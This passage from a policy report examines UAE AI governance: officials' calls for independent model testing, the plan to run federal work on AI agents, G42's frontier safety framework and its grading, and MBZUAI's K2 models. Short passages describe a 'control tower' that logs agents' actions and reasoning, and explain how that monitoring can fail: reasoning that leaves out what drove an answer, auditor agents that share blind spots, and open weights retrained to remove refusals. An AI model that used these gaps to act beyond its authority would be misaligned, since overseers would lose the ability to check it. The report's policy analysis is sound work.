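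He was frustrated with how slowly governments had moved. He said the UAE had taken part in talks at the G20, the G7 and the UN since people first warned that an early OpenAI model was too dangerous to release, and that there was still no consensus. After nine years as minister, he did not want to look back in another nine and find no progress. He did not mention the Seoul thresholds, for which the UAE and other governments had already set a deadline and missed it.

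Two opportunities to press for a deadline came in the following weeks. More than 120 countries discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in November and agreed only to keep talking for another two years, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Later that month, Noura Al Kaabi, an Emirati minister of state, attended a summit on AI safety in Barbados. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) covers her remarks on languages, cultural heritage, schools and the Falcon models, but mentions neither weapons nor a deadline. The state news agency may have left something out, but it would have had good reason to report it if she had repeated Al Olama's call.

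### The World Government Summit

Dubai has its own platform for talking about AI risk, the World Government Summit, which brings heads of government, ministers and executives to the city each year. It is much older than the international AI summits and, unlike them, has no joint declaration for governments to sign.

Elon Musk spoke there in February 2017. He told Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the summit, that an AI much smarter than the smartest human would be dangerous, and he urged governments to pay close attention. This was an unusually direct warning to officials at the time. The UAE appointed Al Olama as its first AI minister that October, but the timing alone does not show that Musk influenced the decision, and Al Olama's main job was to spread the use of AI. Al Gergawi now chairs the committee responsible for moving half of the federal government's operations to AI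 agents.

The Global Governance of AI Roundtable, a series that began in 2018, was more substantial. Its organisers, including The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, brought together experts from governments, companies and universities to discuss how countries might govern AI jointly. They published reports of the discussions and helped people in the field meet several years before Bletchley. The reports did not bind any government or lead the UAE to set up a body to test models.

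Al Olama interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by video in February 2024. Altman said he was less worried about killer robots than about subtle misalignments between AI systems and society that could cause serious harm without anyone intending it. He suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and thought the UAE could be a place to try out rules. No such body exists. OpenAI had been a partner of G42 since October 2023, so the conversation was useful to both sides.

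Musk came back by video in February 2025, the same week as the Paris summit, and this time Al Olama interviewed him. He talked about cutting the American government and about Grok, his company's AI model. The most concrete result was an agreement for his tunnelling company to explore an underground transport system in Dubai.

A conference can still be useful just by exposing ministers to an idea. Several people who heard Musk in 2017 have since had to decide how far to trust AI systems, and he may have made some of them more cautious. But the summit brings Dubai publicity and business contacts whatever its speakers say about catastrophe, so inviting them is very weak evidence that the hosts share their fears.

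### "Nobody is going to slow down"

Al Bannai made a more specific proposal about frontier models than Al Olama did. He told an Abu Dhabi conference on 6 October 2026 that countries should stop expecting the AI race to slow down, because everyone was "pushing ahead at full steam". He said they should instead work out how to test increasingly powerful models, especially those that will be used in critical systems. Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) reports that he did not think companies should be the only judges of their own models' safety. He wanted independent reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology, with closer scrutiny for an AI that works in a hospital than for one that writes emails.

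Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026) reports that several leaders of American AI companies had by then called for a slower pace. Altman told Time that "it is a good time to slow down", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged companies to coordinate slowdowns when needed. In July, more than 1,000 employees of large AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that frontier companies must slow down, but only as much as they could while staying ahead of China. Bill Gates disagreed and thought companies could add safety features without slowing down.

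Al Bannai was closer to some of these people than his remark suggests. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* also proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, a form of the independent checking that Al Bannai wants. Their disagreement is about what happens when a model fails a test. The developer may release the model anyway unless the tester can delay it, and a delay would slow the developer down, at least for that model. Al Bannai would therefore need to accept some slowing for his independent tests to prevent much harm.

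His prediction may still be right about the race as a whole. A laboratory that pauses alone could lose customers and staff to its rivals, and neither the US nor China wants to be second. Two executives at the same Abu Dhabi conference agreed with him, though their companies sell storage and software to the industry. But the heads of two leading laboratories, who know their competitors better than he does, were among those calling for a slower pace. Predictions like his can also be self-fulfilling, because each company has less reason to hold back if it thinks the others won't.

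The argument also suits the UAE's interests. Al Bannai is the secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the parent of TII, which makes the Falcon models. He said TII used to compete at the frontier of large language models but now focuses more on smaller, specialised ones. Rules for testing frontier models would therefore mostly affect American and Chinese developers. The UAE would gain a say over their products with little effect on its own, and could present itself as a responsible neutral country.

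The proposal still makes sense, because developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models, and a government that buys models from abroad has good reason to want an independent opinion. It would be more convincing if Al Bannai had offered a Falcon model for the first test or named an organisation to do the testing. Neither Khaleej Times nor Gulf News' *You won't be able to miss them* (2026) reports that he did either in the speech. TII reports to a council that he runs, so he could probably arrange an outside test of its next model without waiting for an international agreement.

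He connected testing with sovereignty, by which he meant a country's ability to understand, change and test the AI it depends on. He said a country that cannot control a model's weights is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". According to Gulf News, he also thought that people need to understand a model they did not build before they can design effective circuit breakers (safeguards that stop it from acting). He has a point about access, because a tester with the weights can look inside the model and retrain it to bring out abilities its developer has suppressed, which is difficult for someone who can only send it questions.

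But the UAE also uses what Al Bannai called "best-in-class closed models", whose developers do not share the weights. By his own argument, the country is a hostage where it relies on those models, and the most dangerous abilities are likely to appear in them before Falcon. Engineers can learn how such systems fail in general by building a local model, but not what OpenAI's latest model can do. For that, they would need an agreement with OpenAI or help from a government that already has access.

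Al Bannai admitted that a filter TII is developing for AI agents would not catch every failure, saying only that it was "better than nothing". CNN's Becky Anderson, interviewing him on stage, asked about a government that is investor, regulator, customer and builder at once. He acknowledged the tension but said nobody would wait for a perfect way to govern AI. However, a test is hardly independent if the tester and the developer have the same owner, so the UAE would need to solve that problem before other countries trusted its results.

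### Domestic policy

The UAE has adopted a lot of AI policy since 2024, and most of it concerns ordinary public administration.

| Measure | Date | What it does | Connection with frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI charter | July 2024 | Sets principles for developing and using AI | Slight; its principles include safety and human oversight |
| International AI policy | October 2024 | States the UAE's position abroad | Some, but vague |
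| Target for AI agents | April 2026 | Moves half of federal sectors, services and operations to agents within two years | Increases the damage that a faulty or hostile model could do |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | September 2026 | Has 32 AI assistants review policies and laws for ministers | Ordinary administration |
| Agent control tower | Made public in October 2026 | Logs what every federal agent does | Some; monitors agents for acting beyond their authority |
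| Livelihood rule | Made public in October 2026 | Keeps agents away from decisions that affect a person's livelihood | Ordinary administration |
| Agent strategy and FedAI | November 2026 | Sets targets and creates a shared platform for agents | Mostly ordinary administration |
| Cybersecurity policies | November 2026 | Strengthen government networks and plan for a crisis | Indirect; they help against any attacker |

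Al Olama's office adopted the charter on 30 July 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*). In *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the government calls it a "guiding framework" and begins with its wish to be a global leader in the ethical oversight of AI. The charter has 12 principles (Government Transformation, *UAE AI Office launches Charter for Development and Use of AI*), and the first six cover human-machine ties, safety, algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency and human oversight (CDO Magazine, 2024).

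The charter came ten weeks after the Seoul summit and could easily have set out for Emirati developers the risks that the UAE had just recognised in Seoul. A developer could use the principles on safety and human oversight to justify tests for dangerous abilities, but all six headings would fit a charter for hospital software or bank lending.

The international policy followed in October. Al Olama's office wrote it with Sharaf's, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy* (2024). The policy supports international rules that would hold countries to account for developing AI tools that pose risks or cause instability, according to Shetty's *UAE Cabinet Approves Comprehensive Policy on Responsible AI Use* (2024). Such rules could cover a state that built a model for cyberattacks or let a company release a dangerous model. They could also cover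 propaganda, so their scope would depend heavily on how a treaty defined instability.

The government also says openly that it wants international standing. *The UAEs International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists four objectives, two of which are to strengthen the UAE's position as a global leader in AI and its status as a hub for innovation. The first of its six guiding principles is "advancement". Officials can want both influence and safety, and a country usually needs some influence to get a safety rule adopted. But the policy sets no test or threshold for models in the UAE, so the government has given up very little by supporting the policy.

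### Half the government on agents

The largest domestic project is moving government work to AI agents. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced in April 2026 that half of government sectors and services would use agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026) reports that the government will assess ministers and directors partly on how quickly they carry this out. In May the Cabinet set out each ministry's role and approved training for 80,000 federal employees, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026).

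The first four agents deal with purchasing, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Al Gergawi's ministry was already running about 140 AI assistants, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). It later set a target of 75 per cent for its operations, as Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reports, and the Presidential Court set the same target for its services. The September Cabinet meeting that introduced the 32 AI assistants for ministers also approved an AI curriculum for schools and licensing rules for self-driving vehicles, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). These decisions affect many people but have little to do with catastrophic risk.

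The government may reach its target more easily than the announcement implies. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the Emirati company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent was achievable if it meant services in which AI assists, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas would be much harder because of problems with trust and accountability. The government's wording has also softened. The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November covers "models supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), which could include work in which an employee approves every step.

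Al Olama said at the October panel that officials had reviewed all government services and found that about 70 per cent, including passport renewal, could tolerate some use of AI. In the other 30 per cent, a mistake would be too serious. This safeguard is sensible, and it is more than many governments have done. But it hardly limits the project, because a government that wants to automate half of its services can exclude that 30 per cent and still reach its target.

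Officials sorted the services by what would happen if an agent made a mistake, so the sorting gives little information about the underlying model. Passport renewal would still count as a low-risk service even if the agent ran on a model that could explain how to make nerve agents. A government worried about frontier risk would also need to assess what someone could do with the model if they stole it or tricked it into a different task.

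The rule on livelihoods has a similar purpose. Al Olama said agents may not make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood, "especially at this point, because we don't know the true capabilities of technology". People who work on frontier safety use much the same reasoning when they ask for caution until they understand a model better, but he applied it to jobs and incomes. He announced the rule on stage, and the press accounts don't define "livelihood". A tax audit can ruin a small business, so the government must either restrict its tax agent tightly or mean something narrower by the word.

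It is also unclear who is liable when an agent harms someone. Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying that the institution that deployed the agent is responsible. WAM (2026) attributes almost the same words to Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, who was on the same panel. The principle is good, but one quotation with conflicting attributions is not enough to show that the UAE has adopted it.

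The control tower is the domestic measure closest to frontier safety. Al Olama said every federal AI agent has to connect to it, and that it logs every action and "specific thought", the reasoning an agent writes out as it works. Other agents and human staff continuously audit the logs to make sure no agent exceeds its authority. Researchers who worry about loss of control also recommend keeping a record of what an AI system did and why, so that people can check it before the system does more.

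An outsider can predict some of the system's weaknesses without seeing it. Researchers have found that a model's written reasoning sometimes leaves out what led to its answer. Some developers also give customers only a summary of that reasoning, and federal agents may run on commercial models. Auditing agents built on the same model as the agents they audit may overlook the same problems. Human staff can read only a small fraction of what thousands of agents produce, so much depends on how the system selects what to show them.

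The control tower does fairly well on the earlier tests of sincerity. The UAE appears to have built it for its own reasons, since American export rules cover chips, not the government's tax agents. It must also cost money and slow some projects down, though probably not by much. But outsiders cannot check it, because the government has not published the logs, the audit results or a count of the agents it has stopped. As Al Olama described it, the tower covers only agents that the federal government runs. That leaves out G42, TII and the emirate of Abu Dhabi, which has its own plan for an AI-run government by 2027.

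The November strategy brings the agents together on one platform, FedAI, with a single gateway to the models they use. At least 90 per cent of agent systems are to run on secure government infrastructure. A single gateway would let officials cut off a dangerous model across the whole government at once, but it also means one flaw or successful intruder could affect every ministry. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a "zero trust" security policy, under which a network checks every request, even from users who have already logged in. This would make an intruder's work harder.

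WAM's account of the strategy gives targets to halve the time government operations take and improve the quality of their results by 90 per cent. It has no target for safety, and it does not mention the control tower or the rule on livelihoods. The Cabinet also amended the federal government's financial rules to add a section on buying AI. That section could matter more for frontier risk than the rest of the strategy. A government that buys AI for 80,000 employees can ask every supplier for the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, though nothing in WAM's account suggests that the UAE does.

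## What does G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework commit the company to?

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. It commits the company to check whether its most capable models could help with biological weapons or enable automated cyberattacks, and to add safeguards if a model becomes dangerous enough. G42 also promised yearly outside audits and public reports. The written framework compares well with those of much larger companies, but there is far less evidence that G42 uses it. The company's first transparency report, from October 2025, describes committees and procedures at length but includes no biological or cyber test results.

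### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. Nine were American, and the others included G42 and TII from Abu Dhabi, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. The UK government highlighted the Chinese and Emirati companies, probably because several of the American ones had already made similar promises.

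In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit. The framework was to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without safeguards. The company also had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

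That last promise could be very expensive to keep. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments are voluntary. Many of the other promises are similarly flexible. Companies need to consider test results from outside evaluators only "as appropriate", and they can keep commercially sensitive information from the public if they share it with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Sharing information with its home government adds little scrutiny of G42, because that government's national security adviser controls the company.

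G42 met the deadline by a few days and TII missed it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, and TII is not one of them. Ten of the twelve, including G42, come from the original sixteen, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined after Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list TII, Mistral and Zhipu among six companies that had promised a framework but not published one. They updated the paper in 2026, so TII was by then about a year late.

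TII could argue that the promise does not apply to it, because the Seoul commitments define frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and its Falcon models do not. But G42 published a framework even though its own models were also well behind. A framework from TII would also have made Al Bannai's call for independent checks on frontier models more credible.

### Which models and which dangers

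According to the summary on G42's website, the framework applies to the company's "frontier AI models", which G42 promises to test throughout their development and use. The summary gives no cut-off, such as an amount of computing power, for deciding which models count. Under the Seoul definition, the framework might cover none of the models G42 has released. The company may include more models in practice. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a review in which staff pick out "high-risk, edge, and frontier models" for independent testing, and a model could be high-risk without being at the frontier.

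G42 first assesses a model's risks internally, with advice from outside AI safety experts, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). The assessment is meant to show whether the model is close to one of the company's capability thresholds, which METR quotes.

A model crosses the biological threshold if it might enable someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice or automating biological processes. It also crosses that threshold if it might help design new biological weapons with substantially greater potential for damage. A model crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks on secured or unsecured targets in a way that could cause "critical damage".

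These definitions show which dangers G42 has in mind, but two engineers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model had "enabled" a beginner. OpenAI gives a baseline for its High level in biology and chemistry, where a model must provide meaningful help beyond what a novice could get from the tools available in 2021. xAI requires its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That limit measures how often the models refuse rather than what they know, so it is almost worthless against an attacker who gets round the refusals. But a tester with the questions could check whether xAI had met it.

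G42's biological threshold also does not clearly cover a model that helps a trained biologist make a known pathogen, because one half of the definition is about beginners and the other is about new weapons. Microsoft covers roughly this case, but only at its medium level of risk. G42's cyber threshold is broader than OpenAI's High level in one respect, since it includes attacks on unsecured targets and OpenAI specifies "reasonably hardened" ones. But G42 covers only attacks that the model automates, while Amazon also counts the help a model gives to a moderately skilled human attacker.

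Neither threshold covers chemical weapons, even though the UAE and the other governments in Seoul named them alongside biological ones. G42 does seem to test for them. Alongside the framework, G42 (2025) launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform for measuring the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. But a worrying result in chemistry would not cross either threshold, so G42 would have no rule for responding to it.

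G42 also admits that it must develop measures over time for biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems for tasks such as designing proteins. It says there is less research on how to test them. This matters more for G42 than for a company that only makes chatbots, because G42 lists molecular biology among its fields.

G42 has described its position on autonomy inconsistently. Its website lists "Autonomous Operation and Advanced Manipulation" as potential future additions to the thresholds, and METR's table of the dangers each policy covers lists only biology and cyber for G42. But the company's announcement and its transparency report both refer to thresholds for risks from autonomous decision-making. The simplest explanation is that the announcement described a plan as already carried out, and the transparency report copied the mistake. Either way, G42 has named autonomy as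 a concern without defining how autonomous a model must be before the company acts.

Larger developers have gone further on loss of control, though none has solved it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control and for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind describes levels of reasoning at which a model could undermine human control, but calls them exploratory. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were badly underdeveloped across all twelve companies. A model well behind the frontier is less likely to escape human control, so G42's gap is easier to excuse than one at OpenAI would be, although G42 wrote the framework for models it had not yet built.

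### Safeguards for release and for theft

G42 has two scales of safeguards, each with four levels. The deployment scale is meant to prevent misuse by people who have access to a model, and the security scale is meant to stop anyone from stealing its weights.

| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for minimal risks | None beyond the basics; the model may be suitable for open release |
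| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red-teaming, gradual release, adversarial testing | Encryption, access that needs several people's approval, zero-trust networks |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

Using two scales is sensible. A company might safely let the public use a model through its website, with filters and monitoring, while closely guarding the weights. It might also have a model that few people are allowed to use but that would do little harm if stolen.

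Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, appears only at Level 3 of the deployment scale. This is strange, because a company often needs to red-team a model to find out how dangerous it is. G42 says in the transparency report that it requires automated and manual red-teaming, so it probably does more than the summary of the scale implies.

The top level is vague on both scales. Stelling and colleagues found that the framework defines deployment safeguards in detail for the first three levels but not the fourth. This weakness is common in such policies. Anthropic, for example, had specified its ASL-2 safeguards, for less dangerous models, much more precisely than its ASL-3 safeguards. Companies have good reason to leave some details open, because they do not yet know what the most dangerous models will be like, but this leaves outsiders with the least information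 about the safeguards they would most want to check.

One of G42's security goals is to make it highly unlikely that even a state-backed group could obtain a model's weights. This is extremely ambitious, since a determined intelligence agency can bribe staff as well as break into networks. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 a mark of 90 per cent for goals of this kind, the highest of the twelve, but only 10 per cent for evidence that its measures would be enough.

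### Who decides and who checks

In February 2025, G42 set up a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee safety tests, compliance and incident response. G42 named four members: Andrew Jackson, its chief responsible AI officer, who led the board; the head of technology risk; the general counsel; and the head of responsible AI. Stelling and colleagues found that G42 was the only one of the twelve companies with a dedicated risk committee of managers.

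All four board members worked for G42, and Jackson was also the chief executive of Inception, a G42 company that develops AI products and built the group's safety tests. If Inception wanted to release a risky model, Jackson would lead the board that had to judge it. He might know the model better than anyone else on the board, but he would also have a commercial reason to approve it.

By October 2025 the board had become the Frontier AI Governance and Sensitive Use Case Committee, which now also reviews uses of ordinary AI that could harm people. The G42 transparency report does not list the committee's members. The committee sits under an executive council, which gets its authority from G42's chief executive and reports to the company's board of directors. Stelling and colleagues found a committee of directors, or something close to one, overseeing AI risk at only three companies (OpenAI,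 Naver and Anthropic).

G42 promises that staff will report the results of capability tests to the governance board and senior executives at least every six months. Internal auditors will verify that the company follows the framework, and outside auditors will do the same every year. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 the highest mark of the twelve companies for its promise of outside review.

However, an auditor checking compliance can confirm that a team filled in its risk assessment and that the committee met without learning whether the biological tests were any good. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed had the same limit, which Anthropic stated openly. Expert advice on the tests and safeguards could fill this gap, but G42 promises to get it only "as deemed appropriate".

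Employees can report concerns anonymously through a hotline that another company runs, and G42 has a policy against retaliation. This could be one of the more useful safeguards, because the engineer who ran a test is often the first to know that a manager has ignored the result. But it will only help if employees trust it, and some may not, given that Sheikh Tahnoon controls the company.

### An open-weight model, from first test to release

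A hypothetical case shows how much the framework leaves to judgement. Suppose a G42 company plans a large Arabic-English model, much better than its earlier ones, and wants to release the weights so that universities can adapt it. The steps below combine the 2025 framework with the review process G42 described eight months later.

Before training starts, the team writes a risk assessment covering the model's purpose, the people it will affect, and possible problems with bias and privacy. A general review committee reads the assessment and passes it to the frontier committee if the model counts as a frontier model or has a sensitive use. The general committee makes this decision before anyone has tested the model, so if the team describes it as an ordinary language model for universities and the reviewers agree, the frontier committee may never see it.

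Suppose the frontier committee does see the model. After training, testers find that it gives a beginner useful but incomplete advice about growing a pathogen, and that it breaks into simple computer systems by itself but fails against better-defended ones. The framework has no pass mark for either result. The team can argue that the beginner would still have failed and that the cyberattacks would not cause "critical" damage. A cautious tester could argue the opposite from the same wording. G42 can choose whether to ask an outside expert.

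The next decision is the security level, which effectively determines whether an open-weight model is released. Only Level 1, for models with "no significant security risks", allows open release. Level 2 requires G42 to control access to the weights, which it cannot do once anyone can download them. The team therefore has a strong reason to argue for Level 1, and executives who have already announced the release might too.

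Most of the deployment safeguards stop working after an open release. G42 can filter prompts and watch for unusual behaviour while the model runs on its own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without either safeguard, retrain it to remove its refusals, or teach it more biology. The tests before release therefore need to measure what a skilled person could do with the model after changing it. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 zero for explaining how it accounts for such later improvements. Six other companies got 10 per cent or less, but most of them do not have a security level for open release.

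If a committee finds the risk too high at the planning stage, the team must reduce it or the project "does not proceed", which is one of the clearest rules G42 has published. Before release, the committee must also be satisfied that the team has dealt with the risks. Managers can ask for temporary exceptions to G42's general responsible AI policy, but it is unclear whether they can also get exceptions to the frontier framework, a separate document in the same set of rules.

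If the model instead clearly crossed the biological threshold, G42 would, according to its announcement, add safeguards, change the model's behaviour "or limit deployment". The sensible choice would be to keep the weights private and offer the model through G42's own servers, with monitoring. The framework would then have worked, by preventing an irreversible release. A model just below the threshold is a harder case. After releasing the weights, G42 might discover at its next six-monthly review that the testers had been wrong, and it could not withdraw the copies other people had already downloaded.

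### How it compares with other frameworks

METR identified nine elements that appear in many frontier safety policies, and G42's framework has all nine. By METR's count, only five other companies have policies with all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon's and xAI's policies, for example, lack conditions for halting development. The table compares G42's framework with the policies of three of the larger developers, based on findings by METR and by Stelling and colleagues.

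| Element | G42 | Larger developers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Biology and cyber | Google DeepMind adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| Security of model weights | Four levels with detailed goals | Anthropic had no security goal for its ASL-4 level |
| Deployment safeguards | Four levels, the first three in detail | OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for its High level without firmly committing to them |
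| Halting deployment | Has conditions | OpenAI will not deploy a High-level model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks |
| Halting development | Has conditions, but got 25 per cent or less for them | OpenAI commits to halt at its Critical level; it and Anthropic got 50 per cent |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | Included | OpenAI explains several methods and got the highest mark |
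| How often to test | Internal reports at least every six months | Anthropic set both a time limit and a limit on added computing power |
| Accountability | Committee of managers; internal and outside audits | Anthropic had a responsible scaling officer and an outside trust; OpenAI has a safety committee of directors |
| Updating the policy | Promises to refine it continuously | Google DeepMind had reached version 3.0 by September 2025 |

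The Anthropic entries describe version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, so the entries may not describe its current commitments. The comparisons by METR and by Stelling and colleagues both used Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). In May 2026, G42 was still offering its framework for download on a page with no version number or date. The framework dates from February 2025, which is old for this field, and G42 had promised to keep refining it as risks changed.

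METR counts whether a policy contains conditions for halting development. G42's does, but its conditions may never apply because they depend on the company's own judgement of an undefined threshold. Several larger companies' policies have similar weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to take account of what their competitors do, so they could weaken their safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model first.

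### The grade, and who gave it

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and G42's came third.

| Score (per cent) | G42 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 24 | 34 | 33 | 20 | 18 |
| Identifying risks | 17 | 26 | 32 | 22 | 16 |
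| Analysing risks | 18 | 21 | 28 | 21 | 17 |
| Treating risks | 24 | 41 | 38 | 27 | 21 |
| Governance | 38 | 49 | 35 | 11 | 20 |

All twelve frameworks scored low, and one that combined the best parts of each would still get only 51 per cent. G42 came third mostly because of governance, where it ranked second. It scored close to the median for identifying and analysing risks, behind Google DeepMind on both. G42 has therefore set out who will meet and who will audit more fully than how it would recognise a dangerous model.

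The grade is not fully independent. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and they disclose in their footnotes that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also helped, and its comparison also makes G42 look good.

A company that takes advice from experts should end up with a better policy, but G42 may also have learned which sentences earn marks. This doesn't mean either organisation was dishonest, and Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind every mark so that others could check them.

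Stelling and colleagues score companies on their written promises, whether or not the companies keep them. They acknowledge that a company could set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well. Graders who look at what companies do reach different results. For example, Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. G42's rank could also change a lot if the ranking counted published test results.

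### What G42 has shown since

G42's timetable was to set up its governance, basic security and capability definitions in the first six months, expand its safeguards and red-teaming in the next six, and then keep improving. On that schedule, the committees should have been working and the serious testing under way by the time G42 published its transparency report in October 2025.

The report shows that G42 has put real work into managing its AI. The company has a register of all the models it is developing, and separate records of risk assessments and sensitive uses. G42 says 92 per cent of its full-time employees have taken basic training on AI risks and rules.

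Most of the report is about the ordinary harms of AI, such as bias, poor explanations and misuse of personal data. It describes the frontier framework in a few paragraphs, and some of the structures around it were not yet working. The executive council was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not started. G42 wrote of the yearly outside audits in the future tense and did not name an auditor. The framework was only eight months old, so G42 had not broken its promise, but the report is not evidence that anyone outside the company had checked the framework.

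The report also contains no results from biological or cyber tests. It does not name a model that has gone through the framework, or give an example of one that G42 delayed, changed or withheld because of it. When G42 announced the framework, it promised a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments", but the report describes how the company assesses risks and does not include any assessments.

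The transparency report also omits the X-Risks Leaderboard, which G42 had launched to turn the framework into measurable results. The report's section on the company's contributions to independent testing instead describes one leaderboard for medical models and another for Arabic text. Both are useful, and the medical one includes clinical safety, but neither measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

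Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, wrote in the foreword that the company welcomes scrutiny. The report lets outsiders examine how G42 is organised, but not its models. Publishing a framework and a report has probably taken G42 little more than staff time. The company has not described a case in which it gave up something it wanted because of the framework, so the framework is still weak evidence that G42 is concerned about catastrophe.

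### A host more than a developer

G42 could fairly reply that it mostly hosts and adapts AI models and does not build frontier ones. Its largest project is a data-centre campus, and OpenAI is expected to use the first phase. G42's own models may never have come close to either threshold. If so, the company would have had no alarming results to publish and no dangerous release to stop, and the lack of either would not count against it.

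This is probably right about the models G42 has released so far. It is a weaker reason to publish no results, because someone has to test a model to know that it is below a threshold. G42 could report that it tested whether a named model could help with biological weapons and found it well below the threshold. That would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and it would show that G42 runs the tests, which would matter if a later model came close to the threshold.

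Adapting other companies' models can also bring G42 closer to the thresholds than building its own. A team that starts with a strong open-weight model gets most of that model's abilities immediately. Further training can weaken the refusals the original developer put in, even when nobody intends it. The adapted model therefore needs its own tests, beyond those the original developer ran.

G42 has a checklist of more than forty questions for models it buys. The examples in the transparency report cover legal compliance, training data, privacy, bias and the people a system affects. None of the examples covers dangerous capabilities, but G42 does not list all the questions.

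The reply also makes security the most important part of the framework, because a host does not decide whether to train or release OpenAI's models but may have to protect their weights. G42 wrote its security levels for its own models, and it is unclear whether they would apply to a customer's. The rules for the American chips, and for the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) in which G42 runs them, come from agreements with the US and UAE governments. G42's most important promises about frontier models may therefore be in those agreements and in its contracts with customers, where the public cannot read most of them.

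## What do MBZUAI and TII research, and how much of it concerns frontier risk?

MBZUAI and TII both work on AI safety, but little of what they have published about their own models since September 2025 concerns catastrophic risk. MBZUAI mostly tests whether its K2 models refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick them. TII works on cryptography and on controls for AI agents. In November 2026 MBZUAI released the weights of K2-Horizon, a model family that includes its largest model so far. The safety tests it published with them did not cover help with biological or chemical weapons.

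### Priorities, staff and computing power

MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, describes the university's aims mainly as practical benefits. When the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing announced a joint research programme with MBZUAI, he spoke of improving human health, enabling intelligent robotics and driving "sustainable AI at scale". He also said he wanted researchers to pursue breakthroughs responsibly, but he didn't name any particular danger.

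The university's Institute of Foundation Models builds the K2 models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the institute's K2 Team, describes six of them. The smallest has 0.9 billion weights and can run on a phone, while the largest has 375 billion and needs a server with several graphics chips. When the team compared the largest with four other open-weight models, it came first or second on most tests of coding and agentic work. It also beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of using software tools. Its main weakness was expert-level science.

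MBZUAI's developers call K2-Horizon "a frontier fleet", so it would be harder for MBZUAI than for G42 to argue that its models are too weak to need testing for dangerous abilities.

The list of K2-Horizon's core contributors divides them into ten groups, including data, training, evaluation and project management. None is for safety, although some of the 20 people in the evaluation group presumably ran the safety tests.

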